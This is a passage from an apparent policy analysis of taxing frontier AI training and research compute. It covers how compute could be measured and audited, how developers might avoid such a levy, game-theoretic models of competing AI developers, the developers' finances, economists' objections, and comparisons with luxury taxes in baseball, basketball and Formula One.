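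The larger number rests on press reports, mainly in the technology publication The Information. Epoch AI calculated the smaller one by estimating the cost of training each model that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. Neither number comes from OpenAI's accounts. The period Epoch AI used does not match the calendar year of the spending, and its calculation leaves out models that OpenAI trained but never released, so a large failed run would count as research rather than as a final run.

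Epoch AI has also given different figures for OpenAI's total spending on research compute in 2024. In its article on GPT-5, it lists $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", but says that the meaning of this split is unclear and that the numbers are quite uncertain because they come from projections. With a total of $4 billion, final runs would have taken an eighth rather than a tenth. In a comparison published in a series it describes as informal, Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

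So the exact fraction is weak evidence for setting a tax, especially in 2026. The broader claim that final runs used a minority of OpenAI's research compute is better supported, since Epoch AI would have had to underestimate their cost by a factor of four or five for them to have made up half. If the true fraction is an eighth rather than a tenth, a 100 percent levy on final runs would add 12.5 percent to the cost of research compute instead of 10, and a developer could avoid part of that by shifting money from the final run to experiments.

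Epoch AI also infers from the estimate that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from the leader can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A tax on final training runs would charge both developers similar amounts for similar models, although only the leader did the exploratory research. A tax on all research compute would charge the leader more, which suits a policy aimed at the frontier but also helps competitors catch up.

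Research compute is the best of these tax bases for slowing development, since it includes the experiments, the reinforcement learning and the AI agents that a company uses for its own research. Its threshold would also become outdated, but the tax would slow one cause of this, the discovery of better algorithms, because many of them come from the taxed experiments. The tax would not affect ideas that need little computing or that come from universities and other countries. The main difficulty is measurement, because a final training run is one enormous job, while the rest of research is many smaller jobs that run on the same chips used to serve customers.

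### Verified compute disclosures

The most detailed plan for measuring research compute is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026). It proposes a four-step procedure in which AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor check the figures. Dean and Larsen designed the disclosures alongside a 15 percent cap, but a levy could use the same records.

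1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips in one database, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. A research job also carries its owner's name, its code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that it started. For customer service, the company records the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results will feed into training. It keeps the text of the exchange too, unless it has promised the customer not to retain any.
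2. **Adding up and classifying.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much capacity sat idle, for example as spares or in newly delivered racks.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. It includes the conversion ratios for its chips, an estimate of the error and a description of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.
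4. **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Programs that watch for misuse take 4 percent, other research takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers but produces results that are used in training, so Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities research, for a total of 66 percent. A tax office would need the company's total chip-hours as well as these shares, because a company that doubled its chips and kept the same shares would double its research compute.

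The conversion between chips in step 2 affects how much tax a company owes. If an hour on a new chip counts as three H100-hours but does the work of four, the company pays for only three quarters of its computing on that chip. The right ratio can also depend on the job, because chips differ in memory as well as arithmetic speed. Publishing the ratios at least lets others challenge them.

Separating capabilities research from other work takes more judgement. Dean and Larsen count a computing job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and running models internally for any of these purposes. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters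 little as long as a company cannot improve its capabilities much with the compute that falls outside the category.

A broad definition makes cheating harder, but it also taxes useful safety work. If testing a model for dangerous abilities adds to the tax, a developer has a reason to test less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats this as a basic problem and says accounting standards should limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management.

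Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capabilities, and they doubt that a regulator could separate the two. They therefore make their safety allocation of compute depend on publication. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. A levy could similarly exempt research whose code and results the company publishes, which would reduce the need to classify research. They acknowledge that researchers may avoid using the company's real models and methods in published work, making the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter.

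The random sample in step 3 is a stronger check than its size suggests. Suppose a company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reports as other research. The chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects comes from that tenth is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If it has mislabelled only a fiftieth, the chance is about 45 percent for a single disclosure, but almost 100 percent over a year's 26 disclosures. These figures hold only if the auditor recognises a mislabelled project and the company has logged the job.

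Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic procedure good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but this figure does not come from an actual audit. If it refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent, and almost a quarter of that research would escape the levy. On the AI Futures Project's blog the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published the plan quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

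Under the proposal, the disclosures would first appear in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires from large developers. They would later move to financial reports or another document where false statements carry real liability. A tax return would carry that liability from the start. Executives might still lie, and employees might hide computing jobs from them, but liability would give a chief executive good reason to check the numbers before signing.

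### Relabelled research and divided companies

If a tax covers computing used for research but not computing used to serve customers, a developer has a reason to report research as customer use. Its staff could book an experiment under a customer's account, but that would leave traces in the log. A scheme involving a real customer would be harder to detect. An outside contractor could pay to run the developer's model on a million programming problems, grade the answers and sell the graded data back to the developer for training. The developer's records would show an ordinary sale, even though the computing was used for reinforcement learning.

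Lifland and colleagues would forbid companies subject to their allocation rules from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use. Calero's counting rule would suit a levy better. It counts computing as research if research benefits from the output and the company either controls the computing or pays for it through an API. Under that rule, a developer that had arranged the contractor's work would owe tax on the million problems. A developer that bought the finished data from an independent seller might owe nothing, so the law would need a separate rule for purchased data.

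Auditors could also compare the log with outside records. Electricity bills and data-centre contracts show the most computing a company could have done, and customer payments give some idea of how much of it actually went to serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes independent estimates, with uncertainty ranges, of the computing that five large developers use. Such estimates are too imprecise to replace a company's return, but they could show an auditor that the company had left out a large data centre.

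Instead of relabeling its compute, a developer could avoid the levy by splitting into companies that each fall below the threshold. If the levy starts at 60 units of research compute, a developer that uses 100 could divide its work between two subsidiaries with 50 each and pay nothing. Calero proposes counting related companies' compute together. This has a precedent in the November 2026 export rule, which counts a firm as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the firm is registered. According to ChinaTalk, the rule also covers intermediaries that knowingly serve such firms.

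Common ownership is fairly easy to establish, but cooperation between separately owned laboratories is harder to detect. Two laboratories could each do half of the experiments and exchange the results under a contract. A levy could treat them as one developer if they shared unpublished methods or model parameters. Officials would then have to examine contracts as well as share registers, and still allow ordinary research partnerships.

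### Taxing the model or the company

A levy on single runs taxes models, while a levy on research compute in effect taxes companies. The choice resembles an older debate about what to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety laws for frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They suggest applying the law to companies whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

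Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model-based rules because a modern AI system often combines several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on how much computing it uses when it runs. The training compute of any one model is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Some risks do not come from a model at all, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a valuable algorithm. They also expect a definition based on a model's features to go out of date, and they doubt that an agency could revise it well. This problem arose with SB 1047, when critics noted that falling prices would bring ordinary models above its limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. An amendment added a second condition, that the training cost at least $100 million.

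These arguments concern safety duties, but most of them also apply to a levy. A tax on each model would require a rule for when one model ends and the next begins, which is hard to write if a developer keeps improving the same model for years. Developers could also still escape the tax by combining several smaller models. A yearly charge on a company's research compute avoids both problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American developers at the frontier, so a tax office could assign a specialist team to each one.

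Company-based coverage can also misclassify firms. A large firm might pass the threshold through research on self-driving cars or drug design without ever training a general-purpose model. A fairly simple fix is to count only computing for general-purpose models. A small firm might copy a leader's methods and train a dangerous model while spending too little in total to owe the levy. Covering that firm would require a second trigger based on the size of a single run, and even that would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

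## Predicting how competing developers would respond

The earlier example had a single developer and no rivals. Rivals give a developer a further reason to spend, since a slightly better model can take customers from a competitor even if it creates little new demand. The effect of a levy therefore depends partly on what each developer expects the others to do.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits that come with leading the market. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total that all of them spend on training. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied how companies compete for government favours. If a firm spends x and the total is S, it expects to make:

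V × x/S − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (S − x)/S², so it keeps spending until V × (S − x)/S² falls to 1. Since the firms are equal, S = nx, and each of them spends:

x = (n − 1)V/n²

If four firms compete for a prize of $400 billion, each spends $75 billion, for a total of $300 billion. Each expects a profit of $25 billion.

If the government taxes training spending at rate t, each dollar of training costs the firm 1 + t dollars, and the formula becomes x = (n − 1)V/(n²(1 + t)). At a 50 percent rate, each firm spends $50 billion on training and pays $25 billion in tax. Its total outlay is still $75 billion, and its one-in-four chance of winning and its expected profit are unchanged. The government collects $100 billion that the firms would otherwise have spent cancelling out each other's efforts.

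If the levy applies only to spending above $60 billion, a 20 percent rate leads each firm to spend $62.5 billion. When all four firms spend $60 billion, another dollar of training is worth $1.25 to the firm that spends it. At any rate above 25 percent, that dollar costs the firm more than $1.25, so every firm stops at $60 billion, and the tax acts as a cap and raises no revenue.

| Rate | Training per firm, all spending taxed | Total revenue | Training per firm, only spending above $60 billion taxed | Total revenue |
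|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $75 billion | $0 | $75 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $68.2 billion | $27.3 billion | $68.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 20% | $62.5 billion | $50 billion | $62.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 25% | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $50 billion | $100 billion | $60 billion | $0 |

The firms do better under the levy with a threshold than with no levy. If the rate is 25 percent or more, each saves $15 billion and keeps the same chance of winning, so its expected profit rises from $25 billion to $40 billion. This fits what some executives say they want. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same.

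### Assumptions behind the numbers

A 50 percent tax cuts training by exactly a third because only relative spending matters in this contest, and the tax reduces what each firm's dollar buys by the same proportion. If better models also brought in new customers, the prize would grow with training, and firms would give up real income by training less.

A larger prize can offset the tax's effect on spending. Spending rises in proportion to the prize, V, so if V grew from $400 billion to $600 billion, each firm would again spend $75 billion on training despite a 50 percent tax. The rate needed to hold firms at a threshold is even more sensitive to the prize. For a $60 billion threshold, it is 25 percent when the prize is $400 billion, 56 percent when the prize is $500 billion, and 150 percent when it is $800 billion. Officials who underestimated what developers hoped to win would set a rate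 that raised money but didn't hold firms at the threshold.

The firms' response also depends on how reliably spending buys victory. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize that N equal contestants together spend as (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N, where a higher γ means that each improvement costs more than the last. The contest above has γ = 1. If γ is 2, a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its odds against a rival, and each of the four firms spends only $37.5 billion, so the $60 billion threshold would affect none of them. At the other extreme, the formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that four firms spend the entire prize once γ falls to three quarters.

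A tax reduces spending more in other contests. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models one with many entrants, an element of chance and costs that rise with the square of effort. In this model, doubling the prize quadruples spending. Adding a 50 percent tax to its formula cuts spending on training by 56 percent and reduces total outlay, including the tax, by a third.

The simple contest model also assumes that all firms choose their spending at the same time. In practice, AI developers watch one another's announcements and data-centre contracts. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contestants choose one after another, a small number of them can together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. Since more would depend on each extra dollar, a levy would presumably need a higher rate to keep developers from spending past a given threshold.

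Developers may be competing for smaller, more frequent rewards than a single $400 billion prize. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If he is right, a developer that trained less and released two months after its rivals would lose a large part of its income, much more than it would lose if every developer slowed down together.

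#### Unequal firms and outside money

Suppose one of the four firms gets 25 percent more out of each dollar than the others. Without a levy, it spends $93 billion and has a 37 percent chance of winning, while the others spend about $66 billion each. A tax on all spending reduces each firm's spending by the same proportion and doesn't change its chance of winning.

A levy with a threshold that only the leading developer crosses would slow that developer and speed up its competitors. If a 50 percent levy starts at $80 billion, the leader limits its spending to that amount. The other three firms then have a better chance of catching up, so each raises its spending to $70 billion, and total spending on training falls only from $293 billion to $290 billion. Foreign developers outside the tax would have the same reason to speed up. If the levy instead starts at $60 billion, any rate above about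 38 percent keeps each of the four firms' spending at that amount, for a total of $240 billion.

Limited funds reduce the amounts further. If each firm could raise only $60 billion, it would spend all of it on training without a tax, but only $40 billion on training under a 50 percent tax on all spending. New investors could raise that to at most $50 billion, because each additional dollar of training would then cost more than it brought in. Investors with their own reason to want more training, such as a chip maker that would sell more chips, might fund more than that. If they paid a third of every firm's bill, including the tax, they would exactly offset the 50 percent tax.

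### Dearer computing and the "safety tax"

The contest above describes how much developers train, but not whether training less makes the resulting AI systems safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes safety in its model. There, "safety tax" means the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one, not a government charge.

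Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

- p is the performance of the developer's system, and Xp is the computing spent on it.
- s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, and Xs is the computing spent on safety. Odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of no disaster.
- A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance.
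- α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing.
- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects the prize only if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if someone does.

Jensen and colleagues found that when computing becomes more expensive for everyone, which is roughly what a levy would do, identical developers become safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if it is smaller. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1, and that each developer responds to the higher price by halving both kinds of computing. If θ is 2, the odds of safety rise by a factor of 1.41, and a 90 percent chance of no disaster becomes about 93 percent, because having a weaker system to control matters more than having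 less computing to control it with. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety research matters more, and the chance falls from 90 percent to about 88 percent.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cheaper computing may improve safety in some cases, citing a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as language models grow. That finding concerns how models behave in conversation, so it is weak evidence about whether developers could control a system more capable than they are.

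A levy could avoid part of the problem by exempting safety research. The model does not cover a tax on performance computing alone, but its second equation implies that reducing performance computing improves safety whenever θ is positive, as long as the developer does not also cut its safety computing.

Competition usually makes developers in the model less safe. If one developer gets computing cheaply enough, its rivals cannot compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small advantage can be worse than none, because the rivals cut corners on safety to catch up. When performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidizing the weaker developer does more harm than subsidizing the stronger one, because it narrows the gap between them. A tax threshold that only the leader crosses could also narrow the gap, which is a second reason to worry about such a threshold.

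In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. He expects better results from taxes or subsidies that depend on behaviour, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Calero's plan would similarly give a larger allowance to companies with an approved safety case.

These results come from a theoretical model in which computing is the only input and developers cannot enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values instead of proving them.

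### Later models of the race

Two 2026 papers add to this theory, although neither includes a tax. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal developers moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each developer gains from getting there early but considers only its own share of the added risk to everyone. In the main case, each puts half its computing into capability research, and the transition takes 18 months.

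Cutting research to a quarter of computing lengthens the transition only from 18 months to about 22, because chips keep accumulating in the meantime and Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the research computing to double its pace. If he is roughly right, even a levy that halved research spending would lengthen the transition by only about four months. A rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months, but developers would do almost no capability research under that rule.

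In Gan's model, the response also depends strongly on competition. With two developers instead of three, the research share falls from 50 to 11 percent. The share falls to 8 percent if an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning only half as much, and rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, if it improves them twice as much. If a single developer cuts its research almost to nothing, the others reduce their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls by about a quarter as much as it would if all three made the same cut. The scenario's 18 months and its 75 percent risk of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan also leaves out income from customers, which a levy would make relatively more attractive.

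Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. Each firm weighs the future profits it would gain from further development against the added risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If another month adds 3 percent to profits and 1 percent to the risk, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too. A levy would reduce the gain from continuing, so it should lower the level of risk at which each firm would stop if the other did.

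Each firm's decision to stop then depends on what it sees its rival do. If news of a rival's stop arrives slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though both would have stopped if they could have seen each other's actions clearly. The regular compute disclosures needed to collect a levy might therefore also slow development. Fudenberg and Koh add that when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster news can at first make matters worse, because each waits for the other to stop first.

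### Whether developers could simply pay

Anthropic could pay a substantial levy. On Tom's Hardware's estimate of its spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, a 50 percent levy would have cost about $3 billion. According to thezvi, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months and $131 billion on hand. The same levy would have taken about half of Anthropic's revenue a year earlier, but only 18 percent in the first half of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, more than it earned in the whole first half.

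OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had not grown for two months and that the quarter was running almost 20 percent below the company's projections. If half of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 went to research, a 50 percent levy would add about $3 billion to its loss each quarter.

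OpenAI would have to raise that money from investors, who have become more cautious. It raised $122 billion in March. In the autumn it set out to raise at least $30 billion more, then cut the target to $15–20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Even $20 billion would cover less than two quarters of losses at the latest rate.

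Google can pay for training out of the profits of its parent company, Alphabet, which come largely from advertising. According to Hindustan Times, Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Google therefore gains something even if Anthropic outcompetes it, which should slightly weaken its incentive to outspend Anthropic.

The same levy rate would be a manageable expense for Google and Anthropic but a serious one for OpenAI. If a levy drove one of four equal firms out of the contest, total training spending before tax would fall from $300 billion to $267 billion, but each remaining firm would increase its spending from $75 billion to $89 billion.

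A levy's effect also depends on how willing developers are to pay it, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that it already gives up a great deal of income for research. It earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, or almost $7 for each dollar of computing that served customers, and it is short of computing to serve them. An extra dollar of customer computing would surely earn less than that average. But if it earned $3, each dollar of computing used for research would cost Anthropic $3 in lost sales, and a 50 percent levy would raise that cost to $3.50. In the simple contest, this would reduce training by only a seventh, rather than a third. A one-third reduction would take a levy of 150 percent. This is a strong reason to doubt that a moderate levy would reduce training much while chips are scarce.

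Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware, so a levy would mostly change how the company used its chips in the first year or so. Any effect on how many it ordered would come later.

### Substituting better algorithms

A levy on computing gives developers a reason to get more out of each operation. The models by Jensen and colleagues and by Gan leave out this incentive, so both may overstate how much a levy would slow progress.

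If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as the research cited in the last section found, they would make up for a one-third cut in compute in a little over five months and for a halving in nine. A levy at a constant rate would therefore delay each level of ability by some months but would not keep progress slow afterwards. Slowing progress for years would require a rate that kept rising, or a levy that also slowed the search for better algorithms.

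A levy on final training runs alone would push developers towards experiments, and some of those would lead to methods that reduce the tax on the next run. A levy on research compute would limit this somewhat, since it also covers the experiments.

But developers already have good reason to economise. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of each task by about 40 percent from its predecessor's level, through lower prices and better efficiency. These savings are in serving customers rather than in training, but they suggest that developers may have made the easiest savings before any levy arrives. It is unknown how much more a tax would lead them to save.

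### Taxing a productive input

Some economists object that a levy would waste output even if developers responded exactly as intended. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, bases his case on a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which showed that a government that can freely tax final goods and pure profits should not tax the inputs businesses use to make those goods.

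Suppose a drug company can screen a chemical with $100 of computing or $120 of laboratory work. It chooses computing. A 50 percent tax raises the price of computing to $150, so the company switches to the laboratory. The same result now takes $20 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without changing how the company screens chemicals.

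Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, and that taxing capital that can easily move or shrink lowers workers' wages. He also suggests that computing may deserve a Pigouvian subsidy for the useful knowledge it spreads. He is unsure how large these benefits are, and says that some of the learning may stay inside Nvidia.

ITIF makes the same case in terms of growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects American labour productivity to rise by 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3 percent in many years of the 1960s. ITIF counts on AI to close much of that gap, which would make output per hour about 17 percent higher after ten years than the forecast implies.

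Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* rejects the comparison with taxes on cigarettes or carbon, arguing that cutting AI use across the board would cost far more than the disruption it prevented. Reason Foundation and Albrecht both quote the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare a tax on computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

These objections are weaker against a levy confined to frontier training, because the drug company would not pay it when using a finished model. Albrecht argues that taxing training would still raise the price of every product built on the model. But a developer pays for training once, regardless of how many people use the model, so the levy would not increase the cost of answering one more question. The main loss would be a longer wait for better models.

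Another, more basic reply is that Diamond and Mirrlees assumed production does no harm to outsiders, so their result does not rule out a Pigouvian tax on a harmful input such as coal. Albrecht accepts this principle but complains that people can claim an externality for almost anything, including that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

The contest also seems to harm the developers themselves, since much of what each spends only cancels out what the others spend. The 50 percent tax turned $100 billion of that spending into public revenue without reducing anyone's expected profit. But the spending is pure waste only if the extra training creates nothing of value beyond deciding who wins, which would not be true of a research race that also produced new medicines.

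To justify a levy, its supporters have to show that the next dollar spent on frontier training does outsiders more harm than good, and that slower training reduces the harm. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety researchers use the extra time to learn. If they learn nothing, delay makes matters worse, because the world spends more months with dangerous systems that are no better understood.

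Even then, the right rate would depend heavily on the estimated risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. If an extra $1 billion of training raises its probability by one in a million, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the rate should be 100 percent before subtracting any benefits to outsiders. If it raises the probability by one in a hundred million, the rate should be 1 percent, and modest benefits to outsiders would turn the levy into a subsidy.

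## How luxury taxes work in sports leagues

Major League Baseball (MLB) and the National Basketball Association (NBA) let rich teams outspend their rivals but charge them for it. Baseball's luxury tax has had its present form since 2003, and basketball has had one in almost every season since 2001. Their records show how determined competitors respond to a rising charge, something nobody can yet observe in AI. No published proposal for a training levy seems to draw on sports leagues, so the comparison is only an analogy.

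### Baseball's tax

MLB's owners and the players' union agree on the tax thresholds years ahead, in the contract that governs players' pay. Under the latest contract, the thresholds rise from $230 million in 2022 to $244 million in 2026, according to the league's summary, *MLB, MLBPA agree to new CBA; season to start April 7*. A team pays tax only on the part of its payroll above the threshold. The rate depends on how far the team exceeds the threshold and for how many years in a row.

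| Payroll in 2026 | First year over | Second year in a row | Third year or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $244–264 million | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| $264–284 million | 32% | 42% | 62% |
| $284–304 million | 62.5% | 75% | 95% |
| Above $304 million | 80% | 90% | 110% |

A team at least $40 million over the threshold also picks ten places later in the yearly draft of young players. Owners and players added the top tax tier in 2022 to slow spending by New York Mets owner Steve Cohen. Associated Press' *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax* gives the tier's nickname as the "Cohen Tax".

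The largest bill so far was the Los Angeles Dodgers' for 2025. According to the same report, their taxable payroll that year was $417.3 million, against a threshold of $241 million, and they were over the threshold for the fifth year in a row.

| Part of the Dodgers' payroll | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First $20 million above the threshold | 50% | $10.0 million |
| Next $20 million | 62% | $12.4 million |
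| Next $20 million | 95% | $19.0 million |
| Remaining $116.3 million | 110% | $127.9 million |
| Total | | $169.3 million |

The official tax bill was $169.4 million, and rounding explains the difference. The last dollar of salary cost the Dodgers $2.10, including tax. A team in its first year over the threshold would have owed about $116 million in tax on the same payroll.

One season under the threshold returns a team to the first-year rates. The Toronto Blue Jays traded players away in 2024 to get under, and in 2025 they owed $13.6 million. The Associated Press puts the saving at about $21 million, although the rates it lists imply about $14 million. The rule creates a notch at the threshold, where a tiny difference in payroll can greatly change the next year's tax. Suppose a team was over the threshold in each of the past two years and plans to be $60 million over next year. If it goes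 over this year too, it will owe $41.4 million next year. If it finishes this year just under, it will owe $22.9 million, which is $18.5 million less.

When calculating a team's taxable payroll, MLB counts a contract at its average yearly value and includes payments in kind. A stadium suite and an interpreter for Shohei Ohtani added $949,244 to the Dodgers' taxable payroll. MLB also discounts deferred pay, and its ordinary payroll figures use a similar discount. In those ordinary figures, Ohtani's $70 million salary counted as $28.2 million because $68 million of it is not due until 2035, according to Associated Press' *The Dodgers shattered MLB's spending record at $515 million in 2025* (2026).

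The first $3.5 million of the tax each year pays for player benefits. Half of the rest goes into players' retirement accounts. The league's commissioner divides the other half among teams that qualify for revenue sharing and have increased their local income from sources other than broadcasting. In 2025 each half came to about $200 million. Associated Press' *World Series champion Dodgers top MLB luxury tax at $103 million* reports that the league and the union made an exception for 2024, allowing payments of up to $15 million each to teams whose local broadcasting income had fallen.

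### Basketball's steeper rates and "aprons"

The NBA ties its tax threshold to its salary cap, which follows league revenue. The tax began at a payroll of $187.9 million in the 2025–26 season, according to Associated Press' *NBA sets salary cap for 2025-26 at $155M*, and begins at $200.4 million in 2026–27, according to Ministry of Sport's *NBA Confirms Salary Cap and Financial Thresholds for 2026-27 Season* (2026). The salary cap is soft, meaning that a team above it can still add players, but only through exceptions listed in the rules.

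ShamSports' *The CBA Glossary*, which quotes the NBA's labour agreement, lists much higher tax rates than baseball's. Each tax bracket widens with the salary cap, from $5 million in 2023–24 to about $5.7 million in 2025–26. A team pays the repeater rates if it was above the tax threshold in at least three of the previous four seasons.

| Payroll above the line, 2025–26 | Standard tax per dollar | Repeater tax per dollar |
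|---|---|---|
| First $5.7 million | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Second $5.7 million | $1.25 | $3.25 |
| Third $5.7 million | $3.50 | $5.50 |
| Fourth $5.7 million | $4.75 | $6.75 |
| Each further $5.7 million | 50 cents more than the bracket before | 50 cents more than the bracket before |

The Golden State Warriors, a repeater team, had a payroll of $205.1 million according to Basketball Reference's *NBA Contracts Summary*, about $17.2 million over the tax line. The first three brackets cost them $17.1 million, $18.5 million and $31.3 million. The remaining $165,000 fell into the fourth bracket and cost $1.1 million. The total of $67.9 million matches the bill that Hoops Rumors (2026) reports. The Cleveland Cavaliers went about $24.5 million over but owed almost the same amount, $68.7 million, because they paid the standard rates.

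In the two previous seasons the standard rates were $1.50, $1.75, $2.50 and $3.25 for the first four brackets. The new schedule has lower rates for teams slightly over the tax threshold and higher rates for those far above it.

Two further limits, called aprons, sit above the tax line. They restrict how a team may add players, and a team can't pay to avoid the restrictions. In 2025–26 the first apron was $195.9 million and the second was $207.8 million. According to Front Office Sports, the first apron becomes a hard cap for a team that acquires a player through a sign-and-trade, in which his old team signs him to a new contract and immediately trades him. The second apron becomes a hard cap for a team that sends cash in a trade. Bleacher Report explains that a team already above the second apron can't use an exception that lets other taxpaying teams sign a player for up to $5.7 million.

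Half of the tax goes to the league, partly for revenue sharing, according to Sports Business Classroom. The other half goes in equal shares to the teams under the tax line. The seven tax bills for 2025–26 total about $223 million, so each of the other 23 teams should receive a little under $5 million. A team one dollar over the line loses its whole share, which makes the line another notch. In the first season in which teams paid the tax, the San Antonio Spurs finished $187,000 over and lost a share worth about $15 million. At that time the league calculated the threshold after the season ended, so teams had to guess the figure. Since 2005 the league has announced it in advance.

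### Hard limits in American football and Formula One

The National Football League (NFL) does not let teams pay to exceed its salary cap. The cap was $279.2 million in 2025, and the league can reject a contract that would take a team over it. Teams still have some control over when spending counts toward the cap, because the league spreads a signing bonus over as many as five years. A $50 million bonus on a five-year contract counts as $10 million a year, even if the player receives all of it at once. Similarly, in the earlier AI chip example, a longer accounting life reduced the recorded cost of the same training run.

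Formula One is a closer parallel to AI because its cost cap covers research and development. The cap began in 2021 at $145 million a team and excludes drivers' salaries and marketing. In October 2022 the FIA, the sport's governing body, announced that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 limit by about £1.9 million, or 1.6 percent. It fined the team $7 million and cut its allowance for aerodynamic testing by 10 percent for a year. The FIA said that if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly, the excess would have been about 0.4 percent.

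The penalty came ten months after Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the 2021 drivers' title, and he kept the title. When officials check spending afterwards, they can punish a breach without undoing the advantage it gave. The reduced testing did not visibly hold the team back either. Red Bull won 21 of 22 races in 2023, although its engineers had probably done much of the work on the 2023 car before the penalty began.

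Formula One also limits wind-tunnel time and the computing that teams use to simulate airflow. The leading team gets the smallest allowance and the last-placed team the largest. This graduated limit on research compute is meant to close the gap between teams, and it does not stop the cars from getting faster.

### Whether the taxes restrain spending

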